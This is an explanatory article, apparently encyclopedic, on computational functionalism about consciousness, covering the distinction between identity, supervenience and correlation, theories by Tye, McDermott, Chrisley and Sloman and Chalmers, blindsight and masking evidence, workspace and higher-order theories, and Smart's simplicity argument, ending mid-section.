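# Computational functionalism about consciousness: whether experience is the data a system processes, and how use gives data its meaning

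## The claim that experience is computation, and the ideas it rests on

Computational functionalism is the view in philosophy of mind that a conscious experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain, is a computational state of the creature or machine that has it. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), it has been the dominant framework of recent decades, but biological naturalism, the view that only the right kind of living system can be conscious, has lately gained ground. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) calls computational functionalism promising but highly debated.

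The claim that experience is computation has weaker and stronger versions. The strongest holds that an experience is identical to certain data that the system having the experience is processing. It also holds that what those data represent, and therefore what the experience is of, depends on how the system uses them.

The claim that experience is the data a system processes fails if two systems could process the same data in the same way while one saw red and the other saw green, or saw nothing. It also fails if experience and data are two separate things that always occur together because of a law of nature. Matching brain recordings with people's reports would not reveal this, since the two would occur together either way. The claim that use gives data its meaning fails if two systems could use their data in exactly the same way and the data still stood for different things. The whole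 thesis fails if there is no fact about which computation a physical system performs, because there would then be nothing definite for the experience to be.

### Experience, role and data

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, a phrase Thomas Nagel made standard in 1974. Access consciousness, a term from the philosopher Ned Block, is the availability of information to a system for reasoning, report and guiding action. Hardly anyone objects to a computational account of access, because access is defined by what a system can do with its information. The dispute is about experience and its phenomenal character, which is what a particular experience is like for its subject. For example,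 seeing red and seeing green differ in phenomenal character.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is what it is because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately crude example, in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and (unless some stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. If the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, plays that role in humans, then humans are in pain when their C-fibres fire. A Martian with silicon parts that play the same role is in pain too. The idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state is called multiple realisability.

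A fruit-sorting machine can introduce the rest of the vocabulary. As fruit rolls past, a colour sensor writes 1 into a one-bit register, R, if the fruit is red and 0 if it is green. A 1 in R opens the left gate, and a 0 opens the right. Nobody claims that the sorter is conscious, but it is a useful example because we can see how every part of it works.

The sorter's data are the states of R, physical states that the machine stores, reads, changes and acts on. In *The Mind as Neural Software?*, the philosopher Piccinini similarly uses "digit" for the physical states that a computer manipulates, whether or not they represent numbers. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing, say a voltage of three volts in a small circuit. Its content is what it represents, here that the fruit is red. Content can be wrong. If a green apple is under a red lamp, R will hold 1 and represent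 the apple as red, even though nothing is wrong with the voltage. The use of the data is what the machine does with them. Here, the gate mechanism reads R and sends the apple left.

A physical system implements a computation when it actually carries that computation out. Something is observer-relative when it holds only under an interpretation that someone imposes. An engineer could relabel the circuit's high voltage "0" and its low voltage "1", and every apple would still go where it went before, so at least the labels are observer-relative. It is harder to say whether the computation is too.

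When someone looks at a ripe tomato, their visual system holds data about the colour of its surface, and other processes use those data to pick the tomato, name its colour or remember it later. According to the strong thesis, the experience of red is just those data being used in these ways.

### Correlation, causation, supervenience and identity

Writers on consciousness often conflate four relations that an experience might have to a computation, and only one of them is identity, meaning that the experience is the computation.

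The weakest claim is that experience and computation are correlated, meaning that they occur together. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) explicitly seeks only this kind of link. The theories it considers concern which neural processes or computations are "associated with" consciousness. They do not address the hard problem of explaining why any physical or computational process is accompanied by experience at all. Laboratory research on the "neural correlates of consciousness" has the same limited aim.

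A cause and its effect are two things, so if data in the visual system cause an experience of red, the experience is a further event, and somebody still has to say what kind of event it is. *Does neural computation feel like something?* describes computational functionalism in these causal terms, with consciousness arising from computational processes. "Arise" is a loose word, and someone who holds that experience is identical to computation might accept it, but it ordinarily describes an effect.

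One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. The total weight of a basket of fruit supervenes on the weights of the individual pieces, because the total cannot change unless the weight of some piece changes. The weights of the pieces can change without changing the total, as when one apple gains a gram and another loses one. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) defines computational functionalism as the view that computational organisation determines consciousness, which is naturally read as the claim that consciousness supervenes on computational organisation.

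Supervenience also comes in different strengths. *When philosophical nuance matters* defines physicalism as the view that consciousness supervenes on the physical "with metaphysical necessity", so no possible world could match ours in every physical respect and differ in experience. A dualist, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical, can accept a weaker version, in which bridge laws pair certain physical or computational states with certain experiences. Experience then supervenes on computation as long as those laws hold.

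Identity means one thing under two descriptions, as with water and H2O. If an experience is identical to some data, neither can occur without the other, so correlation and supervenience follow. Identity also rules out causation between them, because nothing causes itself. Neither correlation nor supervenience implies identity. The Co-Sentience Initiative, which runs a website collecting arguments for and against computational functionalism, defines it as the claim that performing the right computations is "necessary and sufficient" for phenomenal consciousness. This definition falls short of identity, because a bridge law linking computations to experiences without exception would make a computation necessary and sufficient for an experience distinct from it.

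So an argument may persuade someone of computational functionalism, as most recent authors define it, without supporting the claim that experience is computation. More laboratory data will not show whether experience is computation or is only linked to it by a perfect bridge law, because both views predict the same recordings and reports. J. J. C. Smart, who defended an earlier identity theory, responded to the same kind of problem by appealing to simplicity.

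### From brain states to causal roles

U. T. Place in 1956 and Smart in 1959 argued that each type of mental state is a type of neural state. Besides dualism, the main alternative at the time was behaviourism, which holds that being in a mental state is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Behaviourists had trouble with the fact that a mental state seldom leads to any particular behaviour on its own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gene believes that it is going to rain but takes no umbrella, because he likes singing in the rain. How his belief affects his behaviour depends on what he wants, so a theory of belief has to mention desires too.

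The neural identity theory copes with Gene, since a brain state can interact with other brain states. Its cost lies elsewhere. If pain is a type of human neural state, a creature without that type of state cannot be in pain, however much it resembles us in behaviour and internal organisation. Hilary Putnam made this objection famous in the 1960s, and his own proposal came from the theory of computing. The behaviour of an idealised digital computer can be written down as a machine table, a list of instructions of the form:

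*If the machine is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ.*

In the sorter's table, a red fruit sets R to 1 and opens the left gate, and a green fruit sets R to 0 and opens the right gate, whatever R held before. Nothing in the table requires transistors, so a machine made of water pipes could satisfy it. In more complex machines, the next state depends on the present state as well as the input. Such a table can describe Gene, who responds to the same forecast by taking an umbrella in one state but not in another.

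Piccinini shows that Putnam reached his view in stages. In 1960 Putnam drew only an analogy: mental states and the states of a computing machine are both defined by how they affect, and are affected by, inputs, outputs and one another. He did not equate the two because the mind might not be a causally closed system. In a later paper he allowed that the mind might be something "quite different and more complicated" than such a machine. In another paper of 1967 he finally concluded that mental states are states of a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose table gives the chance of each next state and output. Piccinini points out that the analogy does not entail this conclusion, and he suspects that Putnam was persuaded partly by the belief that everything is an automaton under some description. If the conclusion rests on that belief, it does not distinguish minds from anything else.

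Machine functionalism had an internal difficulty too. A machine-table state is a state of the whole system at a moment. Suppose two people have the same headache and one of them is also thinking about lunch. Their total states differ, and the table contains no item that is just the headache. For this reason most functionalists turned to a method that David Lewis set out in 1972, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. It begins with a theory of the mental states in question, such as the crude theory of pain above. The next step is to join its statements into one, replace each name of a mental state with a variable, and say that there are states that fit:

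*∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, & x tends to produce y, z and w, & x tends to produce wincing or moaning)*

Here *x* stands for pain, *y* for the belief that something is wrong, *z* for the desire to be rid of the state, and *w* for anxiety. The definition is not circular, because the formula contains no mental words and specifies all four states together by their places in a causal pattern.

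Lewis and David Armstrong applied this way of thinking to the everyday truths about the mind that any competent speaker knows. On their version, pain is whatever state fills the pain role, and which state does so is a question for science. In humans it is presumably a neural state, so the causal-role theory led them back to identifying the mind with the brain. The claim that experience is data is similar, but it identifies experience with a stored computational state instead of a neural one. Other functionalists say that pain is the state of having the role filled, whatever fills it, so the two versions of functionalism identify the experience with different things.

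### Functionalism without computation, and the reverse

Lewis's formula doesn't mention computation, and it doesn't need to. Piccinini complains that philosophers keep conflating functionalism with computationalism, which he considers independent theses. Functionalism, as he defines it, is the view that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, or of anything functionally equivalent to a brain. Computationalism is the view that this functional organisation is computational. Computational functionalism combines the two.

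His example of the confusion is Paul Churchland's 2005 argument that functionalism is wrong because the brain is a connectionist network and not a classical computer of the kind Alan Turing described. Even if Churchland is right about the brain, his argument fails because functionalists are not committed to classical computation, or to computation of any kind.

Functionalism and computationalism can each be held without the other. Chandaria and colleagues list functionalist theories on which the organisation that matters is that of a whole living organism, and someone who holds such a theory may deny that this organisation is computational. A biological naturalist can grant that the brain computes but insist that experience depends on the living tissue that does the computing. Functionalism can also be limited to part of the mind. As Piccinini notes, one may take beliefs and desires to be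 functional states but deny that phenomenal experience is one. An argument that thinking is computation therefore needs a further premise to show that experience is computation too.

The slogan that the mind is the software of the brain suggests a machine that stores programs and can swap one for another. Piccinini distinguishes computation from software in this sense. Many computing systems, including the sorter, have no such software, and the strong thesis does not require any. He also distinguishes computational functionalism from a theory of meaning, since he considers the semantic properties of computing systems irrelevant to defining it. The claim that use fixes what data represent is therefore an addition to computational functionalism, and a person could accept that experience is computation while holding some other theory of content.

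### How philosophers and researchers divide

In October and November 2020, 1,785 professional philosophers, 23% of those invited, replied to the PhilPapers survey, which had a hundred questions. About a thousand answered the question on consciousness. Functionalism was the most popular view, with 33.0% accepting or leaning towards it. Dualism had 22.0%, the identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism (the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of matter) 7.5%, and eliminativism (the view that consciousness in the ordinary sense does not exist) 4.5%. Another 22.7% gave some other answer. On a separate question, 62.4% said that there is a hard problem of consciousness and 29.8% said that there is not.

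A third is a plurality but well short of a consensus, and the figure covers functionalism in general. The survey had no option for the computational version, so a philosopher who thinks that experience is identical to data would have had to choose between "functionalism" and "identity theory", which usually means identity with brain states. The number of philosophers who hold the strong thesis is unknown.

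Surveys of researchers have mostly been about machines. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, analysed answers that 166 consciousness researchers gave around two conferences in 2018 and 2019. They found that 67.1% thought machines definitely or probably could have consciousness. Almost the same share, 67.5%, thought that a full account of all functional and behavioural properties would still leave something out, though the paper acknowledges that respondents may have understood that question in more than one way. These majorities must overlap, so at least roughly a third of the sample gave both answers. Evidently, researchers can believe that machines could be conscious without believing that function fully explains experience.

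Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with relevant expertise how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find such systems likely or important, and refer to a survey of a larger and more representative group by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In that survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the year by which there is a 50% chance that AI systems with subjective experience will exist was 2050. Neither figure measures support for computational functionalism. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that a person can reject that view and still expect conscious digital systems, provided that the hardware meets certain non-computational conditions.

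## What in the system the experience is said to be

While an apple rolls through the fruit-sorting machine, the machine's register R holds a voltage that represents a red apple, and the gate mechanism reads that voltage. Someone who says that an experience is data might mean the voltage, what it represents, or the process of writing and reading the voltage.

Leibniz's law helps to keep these apart. It is the principle that identical things share all their properties:

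*If a = b, then whatever is true of a is true of b.*

If an experience of red has some property that the proposed data lack, the two are different things, however reliably they occur together. But a person's knowing about one and not the other does not show that they are different. People know when they are in pain without knowing anything about their nerve fibres, but pain could still be a state of those fibres. Similarly, a child can know that there is water in a glass without knowing that there is H2O in it, even though water is H2O.

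### The vehicle, and the missing green

The simplest candidate is the vehicle, such as the voltage in R. O'Brien and Opie defend a version of this for the brain in *A Connectionist Theory of Phenomenal Experience* (1999). They hold that experience is the explicit representation of information by networks of neurons, where "explicit" means carried by a stable pattern of activity. Information stored in the strengths of the connections between neurons does not count. On their view, it also does not matter what the rest of the brain does with the pattern.

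Leibniz's law does not rule out identifying an experience with a state of the system, even though someone who looks at a lime has an experience of green and nothing in their visual cortex is green. The lime is green, and the experience represents green. A state can represent green without being green, just as R represents red with three volts. The computer scientist Drew McDermott makes the same point in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* with a book about Godzilla, which does not have to be taller than a building.

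The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks that many people misunderstand how the brain works when they feel that the green must turn up somewhere inside. The eye converts light into trains of nerve impulses, and the ear converts pressure waves into impulses of the same general kind. The brain then compares, combines and recodes impulses until some of them drive muscles or glands. If it also turned them back into colours and sounds for an inner viewer, it would have to convert those into impulses again before the person could say or do anything about what they saw. Dennett compares the brain's signals to a DVD, which carries a film's colours and sounds as a pattern of differences and has neither on its surface. A DVD player has to convert the pattern back because its audience is outside the machine. The brain has no audience inside the head that would need such a conversion.

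This removes one objection to the view that experience is data, but it gives no positive reason to accept that view, because someone who rejects the idea of an inner screen can still ask why the impulses come with any experience at all.

### The content

Representationalists start from what the data represent. Fred Dretske, in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), states the general thesis that "all mental facts are representational facts". Michael Tye, in *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), identifies the phenomenal character of an experience with a content that meets four conditions. It is poised, meaning ready to affect beliefs and desires. It is abstract, meaning it need not involve any particular object, so a hallucinated tomato can look just like a real one. It is nonconceptual, so a person can see a shade for which they have no concept. And it is intentional, in the philosophical sense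 of being about something.

The main argument for this view is based on what people find when they introspect. Chrisley and Sloman (2016), in *Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia*, discuss Gilbert Harman's version. When Eloise looks at a painting of a unicorn, she can attend to the unicorn or to the patches of paint that depict it. When she looks at a real tree and tries to attend to her experience instead of the tree, Harman says, she finds only more features of the tree. The difference between seeing red and seeing green would then be only a difference in how things are represented as being, not a difference in "mental paint".

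Chrisley and Sloman are not persuaded, because some features of experience seem to belong to the perceiving rather than to the thing perceived. Text on a computer screen is more legible near the point where a reader is looking, and the legible region moves with the eyes. Someone who gently wiggles a lower eyelid while looking at a tree is aware of motion that they do not take to be the tree's. A representationalist can reply that in the first case the visual system only represents some parts of the screen in more detail than others. The eyelid case is harder to answer, since the content would apparently have to include both movement and a tree that stays still.

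Bodily sensations raise another difficulty for the view that an experience's character is its content. Tye holds that a tickle represents something lightly brushing the skin. McDermott agrees that it represents something, but doubts that anyone has to be able to say exactly what. He imagines a robot with three kinds of pressure sensor in its skin. Together the sensors distinguish most of the contacts that matter, but the same combination of readings indicates different things in different environments. If human touch is like this, a definite sensation could have an indefinite content, and by Leibniz's law the sensation's character could not then be that content.

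Leibniz's law also rules out a careless version of representationalism, on which the experience itself is a content. An experience begins and ends at particular times and belongs to one person, whereas the content that a surface is red has no beginning or end, and two people can share it. Representationalists avoid the problem by identifying the experience with a state that has the content, and the character of the experience with the content. The strong thesis can take the same form, in which the data are the experience and what they represent is what the experience is like.

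### A running process

In computing, a virtual machine is a system such as a running word processor. It has states and causes things to happen, but an engineer can describe how it works without mentioning transistors. In *Virtual machines and consciousness*, Sloman and Chrisley started from the tentative hypothesis that the word "consciousness", although it has no well-defined meaning, refers to aspects of human and animal information processing. Their theory, virtual-machine functionalism, counts what they call qualia among the properties of the virtual-machine states that cause people to think and talk about qualia.

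Describing the system as a virtual machine helps with the problem that a machine table has no separate entry for a headache. A virtual machine can have many partial states at once, some inside others, so one can be the headache and another the thought of lunch.

Chrisley and Sloman suppose that some information-processing systems can attend to the intermediate data structures they build while perceiving. Such a system can discover that its view of a scene has changed because it moved its head, not because the scene changed. It cannot attend to all its data, because its sensory processes overwrite some almost at once and use some only to steer fast movements. Normal speakers process sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning when they understand speech, but only expert linguists become aware of all these levels.

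Their theory nearly equates experience with computation. In a footnote they allow that "identifying" experiences with parts of virtual-machine states may be too strong, because one thing can implement another without being identical to it. They also leave open, as an empirical question, whether any single kind of state underlies people's talk of qualia. If none does, they would be inclined to conclude that there are no qualia, much as chemists concluded that there is no phlogiston.

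### A model of oneself

McDermott asks the reader to imagine a robot that sorts colours as finely as people do, using filters like the pigments in the human eye. Its speech system receives only the resulting judgements of how similar one colour is to another. If asked how it knows that a house is green, the robot can say that the house looks like other green things, but it cannot mention the filters, because its speech system receives no information about them. As far as the robot can tell, green things share a simple quality that it cannot analyse.

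In McDermott's example, a robot sees a straight stick that looks bent in water. To report that the stick *appeared* bent, the robot has to treat the output of its visual system as information about that system as well as about the stick. It therefore needs a self-model, a representation of its own perceiving and acting. McDermott defines a sensation as a particular perceptual event as modelled in the self-model. He uses "virtual consciousness" to mean a system's dependence on a self-model in which perceptions have qualia, some states of affairs are good or bad in themselves, and the system's own decisions are exempt from causal laws. He claims that phenomenal consciousness and virtual consciousness are the same thing. He admits that the evidence for this does not yet exist. It would come from a future cognitive science that found such models in human brains and traced every report of a sensation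 to them.

McDermott holds that a sensation is identical with something in the system, but it is less clear what that is. He denies that the robot's data structures have a quality like greenness, and says they only "support a belief in a quale". He also denies that any part of the brain has experiences, since he thinks experience belongs to the whole system, as life belongs to a whole cell. A sensation might then be the state that does the modelling or the quality that the model describes. These cannot be the same, because the state is complicated and the quality is described as simple. If the sensation is the modelling state, the model misdescribes it. McDermott accepts something like this when he says that consciousness is real but lacks some of the properties people thought it had. Illusionists go further and deny that phenomenal consciousness exists.

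### Information with two aspects

Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, also connects experience with information, but he does not identify them. He takes his notion of information from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who defined it in terms of which of a range of possible states obtains. A light switch can be in countless positions, but they only turn the light on or off, so the switch realises a space of two information states. A scratch on the back of a compact disc does not affect the player, so it does not change the information on the disc.

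Colour experiences also form an abstract space with three dimensions, and the visual system analyses light along three axes. Chalmers infers that the same space occurs in both the brain's processing and experience. He proposes that at least some information has both a physical and a phenomenal aspect.

Chalmers describes this double-aspect principle as a law connecting two domains, which makes it a bridge law, though he calls it "more of an idea than a theory". His reason for not identifying experience with information amounts to an application of Leibniz's law, which says that identical things share all their properties. His earlier paper *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* argues that information-processing captures the structure of experience, such as the fact that orange is more like red than like blue, but not the intrinsic nature of a sensation of red. If that is right, the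 experience has a property that the information state lacks. An identity theorist has to deny that there is such a property, and say that "information state" and "experience" describe the same thing but one description leaves out what the other conveys.

### An unread file, a recording and unnoticed data

Three cases show how much these proposals differ. In the first, a photograph of a tomato is stored on a disk and no program ever opens it. In the second, a device records every state of a person's visual system while they look at a tomato, and later forces the same neurons through the same sequence of states. During the playback, the device produces each state, and the neurons no longer affect one another. In the third, a person's brain processes and uses data while the person is unaware of it.

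| What the experience is | Unread file | Playback | Data used without awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active vehicle (O'Brien and Opie) | No experience, because no pattern is active | Experience, because the patterns recur | Experience, if the patterns are stable |
| A state with poised content (Tye) | No experience, because the content cannot affect beliefs | Depends on whether forced states keep their content and can affect beliefs | No experience, if the content is not poised |
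| Part of a running virtual machine (Chrisley and Sloman) | No experience, because nothing is running | Probably none, because the states no longer cause one another | None, unless the states can give rise to thoughts about experience |
| An event in a self-model (McDermott) | No experience | None, unless a self-model is at work | No experience, because the self-model does not represent them |
| One aspect of information (Chalmers; not an identity) | Open | Depends on which causal pathways remain | Experience, if all information has a phenomenal aspect |

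A photograph of a tomato stored on a disk represents a tomato even if nobody opens the file, but hardly anyone would say that the disk is seeing red. This is a problem for the view that content alone is enough for experience. Tye avoids this problem by requiring that content be poised. Chrisley and Sloman can distinguish a web browser's code on a hard disk, which helps determine what will happen when the user clicks the icon, from the state of running the browser, which does not exist until the user clicks.

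Chalmers's principle does not settle whether the data on a disk in a drawer comes with experience. He says physical information is information only "insofar as it can be processed", and the data on the disk could be processed. He considers restricting the principle to certain kinds of information, but he also takes seriously the possibility that all information comes with experience, so that even a thermostat has very simple experiences.

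The playback reproduces the vehicles, since the neurons go through exactly the same states as before, but no part of the visual system uses what another part has stored. If the person would still see red, then experience does not depend on processes reading and acting on data. If they would not, the same series of vehicles can occur with and without the experience, so the vehicles alone are not the experience. Nobody has run such an experiment, and it is hard to see how it could settle the matter, since a person whose neurons only follow a recording could not give an independent report.

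### Evidence that processing can occur without experience

Researchers can study the case of unnoticed data. In *Visual capacity in the hemianopic field following a restricted occipital ablation* (1974), Weiskrantz, Warrington and colleagues described a patient, D.B. Surgeons had removed part of his primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, and he reported seeing nothing in a large region to his left. When asked to guess what was there, he reached towards lights he said he could not see, and he distinguished an X from an O, and a vertical line from a horizontal one, far more often than chance would predict. His results surprised him, because he thought he had only been guessing. Weiskrantz named this ability blindsight.

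Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, tried to avoid relying on a patient's reports of his own experience. They had another patient, G.Y., make judgements about faint stimuli in his blind field and then bet a small or large amount on each answer. He was right about 70% of the time but placed the larger bet on only about half of his correct answers. He was evidently using visual information without knowing when he had it.

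Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight is qualitatively degraded conscious vision* (2021) that these patients do have visual experiences, but faint and unusual ones that they are cautious about calling seeing. In *Seeing without seeing?* (2008), Overgaard and colleagues asked a patient to rate her experience on a four-step scale, from none to clear, instead of answering yes or no. Her accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, which supports Phillips's view. Bets can also miss faint experiences, since a cautious person may stake little on them.

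Caution about saying yes may not fully explain blindsight, though. *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (Azzopardi and Cowey, 1997) used a measure of sensitivity designed to remove the effect of this caution. G.Y. was more sensitive when he chose which of two intervals contained a stationary stimulus than when he said whether a single interval contained one. People with normal sight did not show this gap with very faint stimuli. This suggests that blindsight differs from normal vision of faint stimuli, but it does not show that G.Y. experienced nothing.

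Masking experiments produce a similar effect in people with healthy brains. In *Imaging unconscious semantic priming* (1998), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues showed participants a number, as a digit or a word, for 43 milliseconds between two strings of random letters. Participants then saw a clearly visible number and pressed one key if it was larger than five and another if it was smaller. They answered about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one. In separate tests, they could not reliably say whether a hidden number had been present or distinguish it from a meaningless string.

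The dispute here is partly about what the brain had processed. In *Parts outweigh the whole (word) in unconscious analysis of meaning*, Abrams and Greenwald (2000) had people repeatedly classify visible words such as "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant. When "smile" later appeared as a hidden word, it affected responses as an unpleasant word would. The participants' brains had apparently responded to fragments of the earlier words rather than to the meaning of the whole word. In *Partial awareness creates the "illusion" of subliminal semantic priming*, Kouider and Dupoux (2004) found that some effects of meaning appeared only when people could make out some of the letters.

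*Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes even for visually masked stimuli* (Peters and Lau, 2015) gives further reason to doubt that awareness was absent. People made a judgement about each of two intervals, only one of which contained a masked pattern, and said which judgement they trusted more. Once they could judge the pattern better than chance, they could also tell which judgement to trust. On this evidence, perception entirely without awareness is harder to produce in healthy people than the earlier experiments suggested.

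O'Brien and Opie need the sceptics to be largely right, since on their view a stable pattern of activity is an experience whatever happens to it next. But the claim that *all* processed data are experienced faces a problem even if blindsight and masking turn out to involve faint experiences. To see depth, the visual system matches small pieces of the left eye's image with pieces of the right eye's and measures how far each has shifted. McDermott points out that people are aware of the depth but completely unaware of the matching and the shifts, even though the brain computes the depth from them. Anyone who still holds that all processed data are experienced must say that something in the head other than the person experiences the matching and the shifts. McDermott finds such hidden selves preposterous, but concedes that to rule them out we would need a theory good enough to identify which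 systems are conscious.

### What a further condition has to do

An identity theorist therefore has to say which processed data are experiences. If data must meet some condition C to be an experience, Leibniz's law makes it awkward to say that the experience is just the data. Suppose the visual cortex forms a pattern representing red a tenth of a second after a tomato comes into view, and the pattern meets C two tenths of a second later, when the experience begins. The pattern and the experience start at different times, so they are not the same thing. The experience would have to be the pattern's *meeting* C, which is something that happens to the data.

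The alternative is to treat "experience" as a word like "president". The president is a particular person, who existed for decades before taking office. In the same way, a pattern could exist first and become an experience later. On this reading there can be experiences that nobody is yet having, or at least states that will become experiences without themselves changing. Theorists who accept unconscious pains and sensations of red have no objection to this. Others will think that a state is not an experience unless it is like something for someone.

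### Availability to the whole system

One proposal for C is that the data must be available throughout the system. The psychologist Bernard Baars developed it in 1988 as the global workspace theory. Many specialised processes, such as those for edges, faces and word sounds, work at the same time, each on its own data. Their results compete for a place in a workspace with a small capacity. The workspace broadcasts the winning data to other processes, including those for memory, planning and speech, and the person can then remember what they saw, reason about it or describe it. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues added an account of how the brain does this. When data enter the workspace, the brain undergoes what they call ignition, in which activity suddenly spreads and sustains itself across distant regions, including the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain.

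Global workspace theory neatly explains masking. The hidden number reaches the processes that compare numbers and prepare a key press, but the mask disrupts its signal before ignition. Data about depth reach the workspace, while data about the shifts between the two eyes' images stay within the visual system. On the strong thesis, seeing red would be the broadcasting of data about red, and the data before the broadcast would be only a precursor to the experience.

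"Available" and "global" are both matters of degree. The sorter's single bit is in one sense available to the whole system, because the gate mechanism can use it and nothing else in the machine could. Few would call that a workspace, but defenders of the theory need a reason for drawing the line at any particular point. Chalmers, who regards direct availability for global control as the best correlate of consciousness, says that the concept has somewhat vague boundaries and is therefore unlikely to appear in a fundamental law. An identity theorist is not looking for a fundamental law, but if experience *is* global availability, then by Leibniz's law experience is vague too, and for some systems it will be indeterminate whether they experience anything.

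### Representing one's own states

Higher-order theories propose instead that a visual state representing a red tomato is conscious because a further state represents it, roughly as one's own seeing of red. The philosopher David Rosenthal takes this further state to be a thought, while William Lycan, following David Armstrong, compares it to an inner sense that scans the mind. The further state does not itself have to be conscious. If it did, it would need another state to represent it, and so on without end.

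Blindsight also fits higher-order theories. D.B.'s brain represented the X, but on such a theory it did not represent him as seeing an X, so he thought he was guessing. McDermott's self-model theory belongs to the same family. In his example, a thermostat that modelled itself as having sensations would be conscious, but it would not be conscious of a temperature reading that did not reach its self-model.

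Higher-order theorists disagree about what the higher-order state contributes. Lycan thinks that monitoring only makes a person aware of a quale that was already there. McDermott "emphatically" denies this and says that self-modelling creates the quale. The disagreement affects what the experience can be identified with, because Lycan takes its redness to belong to the first-order data, while McDermott thinks it depends on the self-model.

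Cases of error make the choice harder to avoid. Suppose that the visual state represents green but the higher-order state represents it as a perception of red. If the person experiences red, the character of the experience does not come from the visual data, so it looks wrong to identify the experience with those data. If the person experiences green, it is unclear why the higher-order state was needed. If there is no visual state at all, only a mistaken higher-order one, a theorist who says that the person still experiences red is treating the higher-order state as sufficient for the experience.

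Another objection is that newborn babies and many animals seem to feel pain, though they may be unable to represent their own mental states. Some people accept that creatures without this ability are not conscious. A forum post, *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that he would be shocked to find newborns sentient, and that he may himself be conscious only when he wonders whether he is. The post objects that Yudkowsky singles out self-modelling from the many things brains do without showing why the others are irrelevant. A higher-order theorist can count more babies and animals as conscious by requiring only a very simple kind of self-representation, but simple machines would then qualify more easily too.

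### The Cogitate experiments

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) reports a large experiment that tested the workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure and not to the computation it performs. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted, and researchers committed to neither ran the experiment.

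The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for half a second, a second or a second and a half. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which picks up the magnetic fields of active neurons. They also recorded from electrodes that patients with epilepsy already had inside their skulls for medical reasons.

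Workspace theorists had predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people were seeing, and that ignition would occur when an image appeared and again when it vanished. The team could tell from prefrontal activity which category of image a person was looking at, but not some other features the person plainly saw, such as which way a face was turned. They also found little sign of ignition when the image vanished. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised with one another for as long as the image lasted. The activity lasted, but the team did not find the sustained synchronisation.

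The missing detail about faces matters most for the claim that an experience is broadcast data. If seeing which way a face is turned consists in broadcasting that information, and broadcasting happens in the prefrontal cortex, the information should be there. A defender can reply that it was there in a form the instruments could not detect, or that broadcasting happens elsewhere. The second reply keeps the general idea of a workspace but gives up part of the theory of how the brain implements it. Every image in the experiment was clearly visible, so it compared one experience with another rather than seeing with failing to see. It also did not test higher-order theories.

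A workspace is not defined in terms of neurons, so people have also looked for workspaces in machines. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models, the AI systems that generate text. Such a finding bears on whether those models meet the condition that workspace theorists set, but it cannot show that the condition is the right one. It also would not settle the disagreement between an identity theorist and Chalmers. If experience is globally available data, a system with a true workspace has experiences, but if a bridge law connects the two, the system has them only if that law covers machines of its kind. A biological naturalist would accept the same finding and deny that the model experiences anything.

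## The argument from simplicity

Since no recording could tell an identity from a perfect bridge law, identity theorists have long appealed to simplicity instead. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experiences occur together with certain states of the brain, or with certain computational states.
2. Two hypotheses fit this equally well. Either the experiences are those states, or they are distinct from them and bridge laws pair the two.
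3. The identity hypothesis posits fewer kinds of thing and fewer basic laws.
4. Of two hypotheses that fit the facts equally well, we should prefer the one that posits less.
5. So we should prefer the identity.

### Smart and the danglers

The classic statement of the argument is Smart's *Sensations and brain processes* (1959). Smart thought that science was on its way to explaining organisms, including human beings, as physical and chemical mechanisms, and that only sensations seemed to be left out. In his view, saying that sensations are correlated with brain processes does not help, because correlation takes two things, so the claim already treats sensations as something additional to brain processes. For example, a detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but can't correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself.

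Smart calls such additions "nomological danglers", a term he takes from the philosopher Herbert Feigl. "Nomological" means having to do with laws of nature, and the sensations dangle because laws lead from the brain to them but no explanation in physics requires them. Smart objects to the laws as much as to the sensations. He expects physicists to discover new basic laws, but only about simple things such as particles. A basic law connecting a sensation with an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike any other in science.

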